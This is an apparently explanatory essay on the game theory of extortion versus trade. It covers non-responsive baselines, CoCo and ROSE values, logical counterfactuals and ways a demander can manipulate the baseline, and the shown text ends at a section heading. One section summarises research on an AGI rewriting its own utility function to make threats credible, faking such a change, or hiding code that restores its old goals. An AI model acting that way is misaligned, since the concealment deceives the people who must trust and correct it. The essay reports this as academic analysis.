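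With the phone call, the calculation happens before the baker spends any money. Agents that only predict each other can do the same without a call, if the customer adopts a policy of paying for bread that the baker made because he predicted she would pay. The baker then covers his costs but still makes only a cent of profit.

Even if customers should pay for costs already sunk in bread, it doesn't follow that a target should pay for what the altered demander spent on changing its preferences. Alice gets something of value from the bread, but the change in preferences is worth nothing to the target. Before the demander spends anything, its best selfish act is to keep quiet, so the ROSE price is 0. If the ROSE value is calculated before the expense, it covers the baker's dollar but not the altered demander's 3. If it is calculated afterwards, it gives the baker one cent and the altered demander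 2.

### Work since 2022

In a comment under the ROSE post, Diffractor announced a possible replacement that would deal with conditional threats, but it turned out to have the same weakness. An edit to the comment describes another candidate that provably avoids the problem but still needs a lot of work. Diffractor's later posts are mostly about updateless reasoning and a mathematical tool called infrafunctions, and no full account of the replacement appears to have followed by 2026.

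Others have continued to develop solutions in which threats count. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the CoCo value to multi-player games that move from one state to another over time. Under this extension, players sometimes get unequal shares even when no group has any threat against the rest over the whole game, because a player who can steer the game towards more valuable states gains bargaining power at each step.

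## Whether the baselines are circular

The decision tree in *Extortion and trade negotiations* takes a default as given and ranks the other outcomes against it. The proposed baselines are meant to replace that default with something a target could calculate from what each side wants and can do. Critics doubt that they remove the need for a default. One objection is that nobody can say what a non-responsive agent does without first naming a status quo. Another is that whether a target labels a demand extortion or trade depends on its response, which depends on the label. A third is that a baseline describes an event the target knows did not happen.

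### What a non-responsive agent does

In the discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, the reader who found non-responsive agents ill defined asked what they respond to instead of incentives, and suggested a random number generator, subliminal messages and pie. Armstrong made the same complaint about the green car example, where the maker threatens to use expensive green paint unless the customer pays an extra £10. He thought that defining a rock was much like defining the status quo, and imagined an automated rock that answers "I'll paint it green" with an offer of £10. The maker has an incentive to threaten this rock. If the rock counts as non-responsive, a customer who pays the £10 does no worse than the rock, so the threat counts as trade.

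The obvious reply is that the automated rock does respond, since its behaviour varies with what the maker threatens. The test requires a fixed act, and the rock has only a fixed policy. A customer who hands over £10 whether or not anyone mentions paint is non-responsive, and so is one who never hands it over. On this reply, any behaviour meets the test if it is fixed independently of the demand.

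In the letters case this is nearly right. The demander gets 0 by keeping quiet and −1 by publishing against a rock that never pays, and 4 and 3 respectively against a rock that always pays 4. It keeps quiet either way, but the target's payoff is 0 with the first rock and −4 with the second. The target can remove this difference by using the rock only to find out what the demander would do, and then taking the payoff from its own best reply as the baseline. If the demander will keep quiet regardless, the best reply is not to pay, and the baseline is 0 with either rock.

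The reply fails when the demander's best act depends on which rock it faces. Suppose one driver in a game of chicken demands that the other swerve, where the payoffs are again 1 for going straight while the other driver swerves, −1 for swerving and −10 for a crash. Against a rock that always swerves, the demander goes straight, so the baseline is −1 and giving in leaves the target no worse off. Against a rock that always goes straight, the demander swerves, so the baseline is 1 and the same demand is extortion. Both rocks are fixed independently of the demand. Asking what the target would do if nothing depended on its choice doesn't help, because the target should swerve if the demander goes straight and go straight if the demander swerves.

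A forum commenter suggested a definition that would specify what the agent does. It defines the status quo as the solution of the game when the time between moves goes to infinity and the players care less and less about anything that comes later. A player who cares only about the present is nearly immune to threats, and also to promises. In the letters case, this player keeps its money, because paying costs 4 now and publication comes later. But the drivers in chicken move at the same time, so there is no delay between their moves to lengthen.

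The charge of circularity therefore holds in games like chicken, where the target's best act depends on what the demander does. Acausal demands are mostly easier to handle. In the acausal letters and river cases, the two agents' acts contribute separately to each payoff, so the demander has the same best act against every rock.

### Two labels that both check out

A comment in the 2010 discussion pointed out that comparing oneself with a non-responsive agent gives other people a reason to become sadistic, so that their threats look like offers. The commenter added that nobody would make that change without expecting a response to it, and ended with "etc. etc." We can follow this regress to its end in the altered-demander case. We assume that the target refuses the original letters demand, and that it pays an altered demander only if it labels the demand as trade.

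- If the label is "trade", the target pays. Altering itself costs the demander 3 and brings in 4, so it gains 1 and goes ahead. It would now rather publish than keep quiet, so refusing would bring the target −10. Paying 4 is better than that, which confirms "trade".
- If the label is "extortion", the target refuses. An altered demander would publish for a gain of 2, having spent 3, and finish with −1. The demander therefore leaves itself alone, the letters stay private and the baseline is 0. Paying 4 would be worse than that, which confirms "extortion".

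A label is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if a target that adopts it and works out how the demander would then behave arrives at the same label. Most of the cases have only one such label. In the letters case without the alteration, a target that starts with the label "trade" still finds that the demander would rather keep quiet than publish for nothing, so the baseline is 0 and the target changes the label to "extortion". In the river case, both starting labels lead to "trade", and the fence and sale cases work the same way.

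There are also cases with no self-consistent label. Suppose a demander can build a mill at a cost of 1. Diverting a river gains it 3 if it has the mill and loses it 1 otherwise. It asks the target for 4 to leave the river alone. If it expects the target to pay, it doesn't build the mill, and without the mill it would not divert the river even if the target never paid. The baseline is then 0 and the demand is extortion. If it expects a refusal, it builds the mill and diverts the river, so the baseline is −10 and the demand is trade. A target that pays for trade and refuses extortion will therefore be wrong whichever label it adopts.

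| Case | Starting from "trade" | Starting from "extortion" | Self-consistent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Extortion | Extortion | Extortion |
| River, fence, sale | Trade | Trade | Trade |
| Altered demander | Trade | Extortion | Both |
| Mill | Extortion | Trade | Neither |

The circularity does no harm in the letters, river, fence and sale cases, where the baseline is the same whatever the target calls the demand. It matters in the altered-demander and mill cases, where the demander can prepare in advance and its preparations depend on what it expects the target to call the demand.

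In the altered-demander case, repeating the calculation won't settle which of the two labels applies, because it returns whichever label it starts from. If the target starts from the label its neighbours already use, the result depends on history that agents without a shared past don't have.

The payoffs are more help. If the target labels the demand "trade", the demander ends up with 1 and the target with −4. If the target labels it "extortion", both get 0. The total is 3 higher under "extortion" because the demander doesn't spend 3 on changing itself. In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, Nesov wondered whether the default might be the outcome in which agents spend less of what they control merely as a means to something else, though he wrote that he didn't see the idea clearly. That default would favour "extortion" here. Yudkowsky's principle that a rational agent should do at least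 as well as a rock, quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, would favour it too. No demander would spend 3 on threatening a rock that never pays, so the rock keeps its letters private and does better than a target that labels the demand "trade".

These arguments base the choice of label on the effects of adopting it. That is a sensible way to choose a policy, but it means the target first decides to refuse and then labels the demand extortion, so the label is no longer its reason for refusing.

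Reaching the better label can also require a large loss. If targets have been paying and an altered demander has already spent its 3, a target that refuses gets −10 this time. Starting to refuse now leaves the target better off only if it deters at least two later demanders, since the target would lose 12 by paying this demander and those two.

### A baseline that did not happen

Nesov's objection applies to any baseline in which the demander makes no demand. If the demand has arrived and it followed from how the demander reasons, then the statement "the demander left the target alone" is false, and may be logically impossible given that reasoning. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Nesov makes the same point by comparing not being blackmailed to getting free Internet access from the Flying Spaghetti Monster, since neither is among the target's options.

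Some readers denied that the other outcome was impossible, arguing that a blackmailer can always back down. One reader imagined a car bomber who backs down after learning that his victim once let someone slash his tyres rather than pay $20. Nesov answered by stipulating that the demander was bound to make the demand, even though the target can't prove it.

Another reader appealed to grammar. "If I did not post this comment you are a pizza" is true on a logician's reading, because its first half is false, but "If I had not posted this comment, you would be a pizza" is plainly false. People reason in the second way all the time without concluding that everything follows from a false premise. Nesov agreed that they do, but asked what makes this reasoning correct. A third suggestion was to treat the alternatives as models of different formal theories that agree on everything the agent can access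 before it decides. The alternatives are then consistent, and they matter because the agent can't yet tell which theory is true of its world.

Much of the objection does not apply to the comparison with a rock. A calculator used only to add 6288 and 1048 would still give a definite answer for 6288 + 1049. Similarly, a demander's decision procedure may have a definite output for a target that never pays, even if the demander never meets one. A target that works out this output isn't assuming anything false.

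That answer works if the target's policy is a separate input to the demander's procedure, but in an acausal demand it may not be. Nesov asked where exactly the "you" we are supposed to replace is, and whether other people's thoughts about you should change too. The baseline in the acausal letters case depends on how we answer these questions. Suppose the demander's policy is to publish unless it predicts payment, and it correctly predicts that the target will pay. We now imagine that the target refuses.

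1. If only the target's own act changes, the demander still predicts payment and keeps quiet. The target gets 0.
2. If the prediction changes as well, but the demander's policy stays the same, the demander publishes. The target gets −10.
3. If the policy also changes, because a demander that foresaw refusal would have had no reason to adopt it, the letters stay private. The target gets 0.

Paying 4 counts as extortion under the first and third calculations and as trade under the second. Making the baseline well defined would require a theory of logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions about what would follow if a procedure gave an output it does not in fact give. The theory would have to settle how far such a change in output spreads.

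Yudkowsky and Soares's rule is that an agent imagining a different choice should also imagine changes in all and only the things that depend on the output of its decision procedure, whether or not the choice causes those changes. The demander's prediction certainly depends on that output, and so does its policy if it derived the policy from the prediction. But they admit that there is no satisfying account yet of how to recognise this dependence, a difficulty they call technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about the twin prime conjecture being false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

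Soares and Fallenstein were less confident. They asked which laws of logic a deterministic program would have to break to output anything other than its actual output, and how this would affect other programs. They weren't sure these questions were meaningful, but they thought updateless decision theory needed some answer to them.

*On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosophical essay, says that impossible suppositions are unnecessary. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A, which is an ordinary supposition because such agents are possible. A target that supposes "I am the kind of agent that refuses" avoids the contradiction, but it would still have to decide whether the demander's policy would be different if the target were that kind of agent. The essay does not favor functional decision theory, and it calls the theory's advice in a blackmail case insane.

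*Embedded Agency* (2019), which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains why the calculation looks easy from outside. Imagining a different agent in a problem requires already having divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes, and making that division is most of the difficulty. In the acausal letters case, the hole has to include the demander's model of the target. *Embedded Agency* also considers whether there might be no correct counterfactuals, but argues that calling them subjective doesn't remove the puzzle, because intelligent agents do something that evidently works when they make decisions.

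Experiment isn't a reliable substitute. An agent can learn about its options by occasionally choosing at random, but *Embedded Agency* warns that this sometimes leads it to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a target pays nineteen times in twenty, and a committed demander publishes the letters whenever it doesn't pay. The target learns that it loses 10 when it refuses. It never observes the payoff of 0 it would get if it were known always to refuse.

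### When deterrence looks like a threat

A target that commits to refusing acts much like the demander. In the letters case, once the demander is committed to publishing, refusing leaves the target 6 worse off than paying would, and leaves the demander with −1 instead of 4. The target accepts the loss for its effect on the demander. In a later forum discussion, someone asked whether "I will ignore all threats" is itself a threat. Someone else compared the vocabulary to an irregular verb: I deter, you escalate, they blackmail. A reader of *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* observed that when firefighters strike, the union and city hall each accuse the other of putting people in danger.

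One forum commenter concluded that abstract reasoning can't favour either side, because swapping the names in a proof that commitments protect targets would turn it into a proof that they protect demanders. The commenter guessed that two perfect reasoners would meet somewhere in the middle. If only one of them could make threats, meeting in the middle might mean that it makes half the threats it could and the other always gives in. The commenter disliked this result but couldn't rule it out.

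The argument assumes that only their names distinguish the two sides, but in the letters case there is another difference. To apply the rock test in the other direction, we replace the demander with a non-responsive agent. If this agent has a fixed act, it publishes or keeps quiet whether or not it is paid, so the target has no reason to pay. Refusing the real demander is then what the target would do anyway. But if the agent has a fixed policy of publishing unless someone pays, the target would pay it, and refuses the real demander only to influence it. This agent is Armstrong's automated rock with the roles reversed. The symmetry therefore holds if a fixed policy counts as non-responsive, but not if only a fixed act does.

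Active punishment is harder to excuse. Suppose the target can spend 2 to make the demander lose 6, and warns that it will do so if the demander harms it. In the letters case, the demander would keep quiet if nothing depended on it, so its baseline is 0. Heeding the warning leaves it at 0, so the warning is not extortion. In the river case, the demander would divert the river and gain 2, so its baseline is 2. Heeding the warning leaves it with 0, and the target would never spend 2 to punish a demander that was going to divert the river regardless. The target is therefore the extortioner, and the demander's request for 4 is trade. Anyone who thinks the target has a right to the water will think these labels should be swapped.

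Poison arrow frogs raise a similar problem. A reader of *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* noted that the poison presumably uses some of the frog's resources and does it no direct good, and that its only purpose is to hurt animals that eat frogs. Without the poison, the predator would have had a meal, so by this test the frog is using extortion to stay alive. Calling the poison self-defence assumes that the frog has a claim to its own body, which is a baseline of ownership.

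### Extortion as an unfair share

Some forum writers concluded, more radically, that extortion isn't a separate kind of demand. In a comment on Armstrong's 2013 post, Oscar Cunningham rewrote the letters case as a division of gains. Suppose the man destroys the letters and puts on the table what their secrecy is worth to him, and the woman does the same. With the numbers used here, he puts down 1 and she puts down 10. Both are now as badly off as if he had published, and there is 11 to divide. The sale works the same way. The seller hands over the object, the buyer gives him £9, and £991 lies on the table.

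Cunningham thought that one division stands out in the letters case, the one in which the blackmailer takes back his 1 and the target takes back her 10. This is what happens if he destroys the letters and asks for nothing. It is a Schelling point, an outcome that people can settle on without talking because it is conspicuous. A target that always insists on a fair share will insist on this division, and so will refuse to pay without needing a special rule about extortion.

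A reader, SilasBarta, added that people speak of blackmail when they sense that giving in would move the Schelling point against them in later dealings. Wedrifid made the arbitrary element explicit by describing "extortion" as how refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game feels from the inside. Wedrifid didn't mean this as a criticism, since some disputes need an arbitrator and established norms can serve as one. Wedrifid also offered evidence that judgments of right and wrong come first: people will call something a threat even when the speaker is only describing what he will do if there is no deal.

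Nesov preferred this to his own 2010 account. He had been trying to explain blackmail without using a status quo or a Schelling point, which both seemed to him about as confusing as blackmail itself. The ultimatum game made the refusal precise without relying on either.

The rules of the ultimatum game fix its baseline, because both players get nothing if the responder rejects, but the letters case has two candidates. If the baseline is publication, an even split has the target pay 4.5, as under the CoCo value, and the demand for 4 is slightly generous. If the baseline is silence, there is nothing to divide and the fair payment is 0. Cunningham used publication as the baseline, then chose the division that gives both sides what they would have had under silence. The outcome without a demand therefore still determines the fair payment, though it is now called a Schelling point. Nesov had complained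 in 2010 that this concept, too, was ill defined and far from formally understood.

Unequal effort also makes it hard to define a fair share without a zero point. Readers of Yudkowsky's fiction discussed a game in which two children solve a puzzle and divide 12 sweets. Suppose one child's effort is equivalent to 3 sweets and the other's to 1. An even split gives them 6 each, and a split in proportion to effort gives them 9 and 3. One reader instead compensated each child for their effort and then halved the remaining 8 sweets, which gives them 7 and 5. That calculation uses neither child playing as the zero point for measuring gains.

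Sometimes the baseline is a fair outcome that never happened. According to a comment in the 2010 discussion, nineteenth-century railways fitted uncomfortable benches in third class so that passengers would pay for second. The passengers were better off than if there had been no train, yet people resent such treatment much as they resent blackmail. The commenter suggested an unwritten rule that anyone who can make you better off at no cost to themselves ought to do it. Under that rule, the baseline is a train with comfortable third-class benches.

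The deflationary view improves matters by treating hard bargaining and extortion as one problem, so a target no longer needs separate rules for threats and prices. The baseline implied by "fair" also doesn't have to come from the past. The ROSE value derives a price of 0 for the letters and 2 for the river from general conditions on bargaining, though only for those who accept that the power to destroy should earn nothing.

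Without some such condition, a fairness rule can favour the demander. In another forum example, a silk merchant meets a series of highwaymen, each able to burn all the silk unless they agree on a split. If the zero point is burnt silk, a fair share for each robber is half of what the merchant has left, so after three robbers the merchant has an eighth of the cargo. One reader, who took a road without robbers as the baseline, replied that the merchant should let the silk burn even if the robber asked for only 1 per cent.

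## How a demander can manipulate the baseline

Most of the baselines depend on what the demander wants and what it can do. A demander that can change either, or mislead the target about either, can therefore make its extortion count as trade.

### Changing preferences

The altered demander manipulates the baseline by paying 3 to acquire a preference for publishing the letters. If the target applies the non-responsive test only after this change, the demand counts as trade.

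Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss when an artificial general intelligence would rewrite its own goals to bargain, make threats or resist blackmail. They take the idea from Stephen Omohundro, who suggested in 2008 that an agent might change its utility function to value revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and then show the changed function to an opponent. They say such a change is likely if the agent expects to do better by its old utility function, the agent cares how others treat it, and others can observe at least part of its utility function.

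The condition about the old utility function makes the change riskier than it looks. If the altered demander publishes, it gets −1 by its new preferences. But the original demander decides whether to make the change, and because it dislikes publishing, it would value that result at −1 − 3 = −4. It would value being paid at 4 − 3 = 1. If it would get nothing without the change, it should change itself only if it thinks the chance of payment is above 80 per cent.

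An agent can avoid this risk by only pretending to change. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent would do better to convince others it had changed than to really change, so others will look for evidence that is hard to fake. An agent could also make a real change but hide a program that later restores its old goals. When agents can only predict each other, pretending works only if the target's model of the demander is too crude for the target to detect it.

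In bargaining theory, whether the change benefits the demander depends on the fallback. The table shows the demander's payoff when both sides accept each method's solution.

| Method | No change | After the change, less its cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium fallback, equal split of the surplus | 0 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| CoCo value | 4.5 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| ROSE value | 0 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The change benefits the demander under an equilibrium fallback because it moves the fallback from silence to publication. Under the CoCo value, the fallback is already publication. Enjoying publication adds only 1.5 to the demander's share, which is less than the cost of 3.

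These numbers support the comment under Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that an equilibrium fallback gives agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. The commenter didn't think this was a very strong argument, because as far as they knew the CoCo value doesn't reward honesty about preferences either. A demander that could pass for the altered one without any loss would gain 1.5 under the CoCo value.

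An equilibrium fallback switches abruptly, so a demander gains most from a small change. Suppose each unit of extra enjoyment costs 1, so moving from −1 to 2 costs 3, as before. A demander that stops just above 0 spends about 1 and receives about 5.

Baselines defined by the absence of one of the parties are harder to manipulate in this way, because the altered demander's demand still counts as extortion under them.

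### Delegation

A demander can hand a threat to someone who would gain by carrying it out, without changing its own preferences. A forum reader found an example in the third season of the television series *24*. The president's former wife draws him into covering up her part in a death. She would like to blackmail him, but she would suffer far more than he if the truth came out, so he has no reason to believe she would reveal it. She therefore sells crucial evidence to the candidate running against him, who would benefit from releasing it and can credibly demand that the president withdraw from the race.

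The candidate would release the evidence even if the president never responded to demands, so his demand counts as trade under the non-responsive test. Another reader replied that a president known to refuse would probably not face the demand. The candidate would still want to buy the evidence and use it, but the former wife would foresee her imprisonment and wouldn't sell. If the test starts from her decision, the scheme is extortion, even though each deal in it benefits both sides.

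Starting from the original owner doesn't always change the result. Suppose a rival would gain 2 by publishing the letters, and offers to suppress them if the target pays 4. If both the rival and the original owner expect the target to refuse, the rival would pay the owner at most 2 for the letters. An owner who would lose 3 from publication wouldn't sell at that price, so the letters stay private and the baseline is 0. If publication would cost the owner only 1, as in the letters case, they could agree on 1.5. The rival would then publish the letters even if nobody expected the target to pay, so the baseline is −10 and the demand is trade.

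A demander can also set up something that cannot back down, such as the Baron's acolyte with his standing orders, or a machine that publishes unless it receives 4. The machine would publish even if it faced a rock, so the non-responsive test gives a baseline of −10.

One forum commenter answered that the target should look for whoever benefits if it gives in. If an agent sends a minion or turns itself into a rock for a single encounter, and later collects the payment, that agent is the demander. If no such agent exists, the machine is a hazard, like a landslide.

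The target of an acausal demand complies by doing something in its own surroundings that the demander values. The demander collects nothing and may never learn that the target complied, so a builder could start the machine, destroy itself, and still get what it wanted. The target would have to work out whose goals its compliance serves, which may be hard when the machine is the only remaining evidence.

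### Disguise

A demander can pretend that its own threat comes from a third party, rather than transferring the threat to one. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* describes this trick, in which the demander asks for money to prevent the third party's attack.

A target that believes the story gets a baseline of −10 from nearly every method. Even imagining the demander absent doesn't help, because the supposed third party would still be there. The commenter who described the trick expected any reasonably sophisticated person to suspect it, leading demanders and targets to try to outwit each other. Because extortion is illegal, a demander may also prefer a story that fools nobody but is hard to prove false in court. Some demanders may believe their own story.

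Armstrong gives milder examples from diplomacy. One negotiator says he has no objection himself, but can't be sure he can control his army when it arrives. Another says his president is crazy and needs some concession. Each tries to move the default in his favour by presenting himself as helping the other side avoid harm that his own side would otherwise do.

People can respond by investigating the third party. Agents that never communicate can't tell each other stories about a third party, but a target may still be wrong about who is responsible for a danger. A demander could exploit this by creating a separate agent to do the harm, which brings back the problem of delegation.

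### Selection without intention

In the last version of Armstrong's photographer example, competition fills lovers' meeting places with photographers although none of them plans it.

Suppose a photographer loses 1 a week on ordinary work, wherever he is. At a meeting place, he also catches one couple a week on camera, and he earns 4 if they pay him to suppress the picture or 0.5 if he publishes it. If all couples pay, he makes 3 a week and stays in business. If they all refuse, he loses 0.5 a week and eventually closes, as photographers elsewhere do.

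The non-responsive test misses this effect. Asking about his motives doesn't help either, because he may have chosen the park for its light, even though he keeps working there only because couples pay him.

A single couple can do little about this. If a share f of couples pay, he breaks even when 4f + 0.5(1 − f) = 1, so f = 1/7. More than six in seven couples would have to refuse before he closed. If fewer refuse, those who do lose their privacy and he stays in business.

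Selection can also produce the preferences of the altered demander without anyone choosing them. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2006) shows that, in almost every game and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player. Evolutionary processes that favour players with higher payoffs will therefore not eliminate such distortions. A player with a small distortion chooses slightly worse actions, but it can gain more from how others respond to it than it loses. If targets pay any demander that would enjoy publishing, demanders who enjoy it slightly will do better than those who don't.

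### Rewards used as threats

All the methods so far rely on harm, but a demander can also threaten to reward someone else. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, analyse a scheme in which an outsider demands a fee from one player in a game and threatens, if refused, to reward the other player for choosing a particular action. They call this non-coercive because the outsider threatens no punishment. The promise of a reward must be binding, since the outsider would have no reason to pay it once the target had refused.

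In their example, the row player chooses Top or Bottom and the column player chooses Left or Right. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Bottom is better for the row player whatever the column player does, and Right is better for the column player, so both get 10. The outsider then asks the row player for 2 and promises the column player 3 for playing Left if the row player refuses.

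1. If the row player pays, the game is otherwise unchanged. The row player gets 10 − 2 = 8.
2. If the row player refuses, Left is worth 8 + 3 = 11 to the column player when the row player chooses Bottom, against 10 for Right. The column player switches to Left and the row player gets 6.
3. The row player therefore pays. The outsider could have asked for anything below 4, and needed to promise only slightly more than 2.

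Players who already get their best outcome in equilibrium are the most exposed, since any change is bad for them. Ramírez and colleagues classify games with two players and two actions each by how the players rank the outcomes, and find that 56.25 per cent are vulnerable to this version of the scheme. The analysis assumes that the players are self-interested and know each other to be rational.

The baselines work well against this scheme. If the row player never pays, the outsider has no reason to spend 3, so the baseline is 10 and the demand for 2 is extortion. The result is the same if we imagine the outsider absent or ask whether the row player gains by being known to refuse. With an equilibrium fallback, the fair fee is 0. If the column player's reactions are taken as given, the CoCo value sets a fee of 0.5, because the outsider can spend 3 to lower the row player's payoff by 4.

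The scheme is a counterexample to the simple rule that extortionists offer to withhold a harm while traders offer a benefit. A second version shows this more clearly, because the outsider offers the reward to the target itself. The payoffs are the same except that, when the row player chooses Top, the column player gets 6 from Left and 4 from Right. The outsider asks the row player for 2 and, if it refuses, promises it 3 for playing Top. With the reward, Top is better for the row player whatever the column player does. The column player foresees this and plays Left, so the row player ends up with 4 + 3 = 7. Paying the fee leaves the row player with 8, so it pays.

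An agent that chooses by policy can also refuse both the fee and the reward. If the column player can predict that the row player will do this, it plays Right and both get 10. The row player must then follow through and choose Bottom, although Top would now bring it 11. Ramírez and colleagues leave the possibility of turning down payments to future work.

The outsider can still keep the baselines from classing its demand as extortion if it combines the scheme with a change in its own preferences. If it came to value the column player's choice of Left at 4, it would pay 3 for it even if the row player never responded. The baseline would then fall to 6, and the fee of 2 would count as trade. Subsidising somebody also looks less suspicious than publishing stolen letters, so a target might not think to ask why the outsider wanted to do it.

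### Asking where the preferences came from

The main reply to these methods is to apply the test from an earlier point. The target asks what the demander would have become, built or bought, and then done, if it had expected targets never to respond. By this test, the altered demander's demand counts as extortion again. Nobody would have built the publishing machine, and the president's former wife would have kept her evidence.

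This reply also settles the mill case, in which neither label was self-consistent. A demander that expected no payment would build the mill and divert the river, so the demand is trade even if the demander never builds the mill.

The reply also doesn't make ordinary sellers count as extortionists. A carpenter may have learned the craft only because customers pay. If customers had never paid, there would be no carpenter and no table, and a customer who buys a table at a price she likes is better off than she would be in that case.

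It is hard to find out whether a demander has changed its own preferences. Two demanders may have identical preferences now, although one always enjoyed the harm and the other made itself enjoy it in order to collect payments. A target that can model only their present reasoning can't tell them apart, and has to rely on a prior about how common each kind is. A demander that has changed itself also has a strong incentive to destroy the evidence. In a story that Miller and colleagues use to introduce their argument, an AI suspects that its past self may have given it false memories. A demander could likewise be mistaken about its own history.

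If a demander's preferences arose by selection, the target has no earlier decision to examine. It can instead ask, as with the photographers, whether demanders like this one would be common if targets had always refused. To answer that, the target needs a theory of how the whole population of demanders developed, and it has little to base one on if it has never observed any of them.

Even a fully known history may not help a single target. Suppose a demander pays 3 once to change its preferences, then demands 4 from each of 100 targets. If one target had been a rock, the demander would still have expected 396 from the others, so it would have made the change and then published the rock's letters for pleasure. If the test goes back to before the change but replaces only that target, the baseline is −10 and the demand is trade. The demand is extortion only if the test replaces all 100 targets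 at once. A target might be justified in replacing them all if its reasoning closely matches the others', since it could then infer their decisions from its own, but not if it merely wishes they would refuse.

### The same incentive on both sides

A target can use several of these methods too. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could deter blackmailers by publicly changing itself to strongly dislike giving in, but they note that this dislike is hard to specify. An opponent who insists on $80 out of $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but it is hard to say how that opponent differs from one who asks for $50, or from a barista who won't give away a $3.95 latte. If both sides of the $100 negotiation change themselves to insist on $80, neither gets anything.

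A fixed policy creates the same problem without any change of preferences. If a demander's policy is to publish unless it is paid, whatever it predicts about the target, it treats a refuser exactly as a demander that enjoys publishing would. The table shows the payoffs in the letters case when each side either fixes its policy independently or adapts it to the other's. The demander's payoff comes first.

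| | Target always refuses | Target adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Demander always publishes unless paid | −1, −10 | 4, −4 |
| Demander adapts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A demander that adapts drops its threat against any target that would refuse, and a target that adapts gives in only to demanders that would persist. Against any given demander, always refusing does no better than adapting. Always refusing helps only when demanders notice the refusal and drop the threat.

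*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* questions whether a target can rely on this. To avoid exploitation, the target doesn't let its policy depend on the demander's, so it can't be very confident that the demander will let its policy depend on the target's. The demander may reason that many agents will comply as long as its demand is unconditional. The post argues that aggressive demands still probably won't be the norm, because more kinds of agent will accept fair ones, but that some agents may have values or beliefs that make the risk worthwhile.

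With these numbers, both sides can easily decide to take it. The unconditional threat is worth making if the demander thinks more than one target in five adapts. Refusing is worth it if the target thinks fewer than four demanders in ten would make the threat regardless, and that the rest threaten only those who pay. Even if both beliefs are reasonable and true of the wider population, a demander who threatens regardless can still meet a target who refuses, and then the letters are published.

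A commenter in a later forum discussion thought that some considerations, such as cooperation among targets, might break the symmetry in targets' favour, but that others might favour demanders. The commenter also described a policy in which the target refuses more often when the demander accurately predicted it before deciding whether to make the threat, and less often when the demander did not. This policy avoids some pointless losses against demanders that were never going to respond to the target's refusal, but it also gives demanders a reason not to predict the target.

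## Responding without first classifying the demand

If a demander can manipulate the baseline, the target might do better to respond without first deciding whether the demand is extortion or trade. Forum writers and researchers have proposed two ways to do this. The target can refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable, or it can leave its answers unchanged and arrange for the threatened act to do no harm.

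### Refusing just often enough

The first proposal takes a rule for the ultimatum game from Yudkowsky's fiction, which a later forum post applies to threats. In the ultimatum game, a responder who is offered 4 out of 10 accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time, so the proposer expects slightly less than the fair share of 5. The target of a threat likewise works out what a fair outcome would give the demander, then gives in with a probability just low enough that the demander expects less than that.

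Let F be the demander's fair payoff, D its payoff if the target gives in, and R its payoff if the target refuses. If D is no greater than F, the target always gives in. Otherwise it gives in with a probability slightly below:

(F − R) / (D − R)

A responder loses less by accepting unfair offers some of the time than by refusing them all. If offered 1 out of 10, the responder accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time and gets about 0.55 on average, instead of nothing. The proposer, who keeps 9 when the offer is accepted, can still expect no more than 5 on average.

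The post's main example of a threat is a game of chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets −1. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. The post assumes that the fair payoff is 2, which is each driver's expected payoff if they toss a coin to decide who swerves.

Suppose the demander commits to going straight. The formula gives 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent. If the target swerves 97 per cent of the time, the demander can expect 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than it would expect from the coin toss.

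Against a demander that goes straight anyway, a target following the rule gets −3.97 on average, compared with −1 if it always swerved and −100 if it never did. The rule therefore helps only if it leads enough demanders to toss the coin instead. If every demander would threaten a target that always swerves, the rule does better than always swerving once about half of them switch to the coin. Never swerving does better than always swerving only once about 97 per cent switch.

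### The rule in the five cases

In the letters case, there is nothing to divide if the letters stay private, so the demander's fair payoff is 0. Let p be the payment, c the cost of publishing, and x the probability that the target refuses. The demander expects (1 − x)p − xc, which is below 0 when:

x > p / (p + c)

If the payment is 4 and the demander loses 1 by publishing, the target must refuse more than 80 per cent of the time. In the game of chicken, refusing 3 per cent of the time was enough because the demander loses 100 in a crash. Here the target must refuse much more often, so it saves little by giving in occasionally. Against a demander that always publishes when refused, it loses about 8.8 on average, compared with 10 if it always refuses.

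In the river case, splitting the surplus of 8 equally gives a price of 6, the same as under an equilibrium fallback. The demander asks for only 4, so the target always pays. If the demander asked for 8, the target would pay slightly less than two thirds of the time.

The table measures the fair payoff by an equal split of the surplus over what would happen without an agreement.

| Case | Demander's fair payoff | Its payoff if the target pays | Its payoff if the target refuses | Target's response |
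|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0 | 4 | −1 | Refuse more than 80% of the time |
| River | 6 | 4 | 2 | Pay |
| Altered demander, judged before the change | 0 | 1 | −4 | Refuse more than 20% of the time |
| Altered demander, judged after the change | 3 | 1 | −1 | Pay |
| Fence | 6 | 4 | 2 | Pay |
| Sale | £495.50 | £891 | £0 | Refuse more than 44% of the time |

Before the demander is altered, it still dislikes publishing, so a fairly small risk of refusal is enough to deter it. After the change, the target treats the same demand as a bargain.

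In the sale, the buyer often rejects a price that would leave her £100 better off. So, unlike a policy of accepting all trades, the rule also limits what a seller can gain by overcharging.

### Where the baseline comes back

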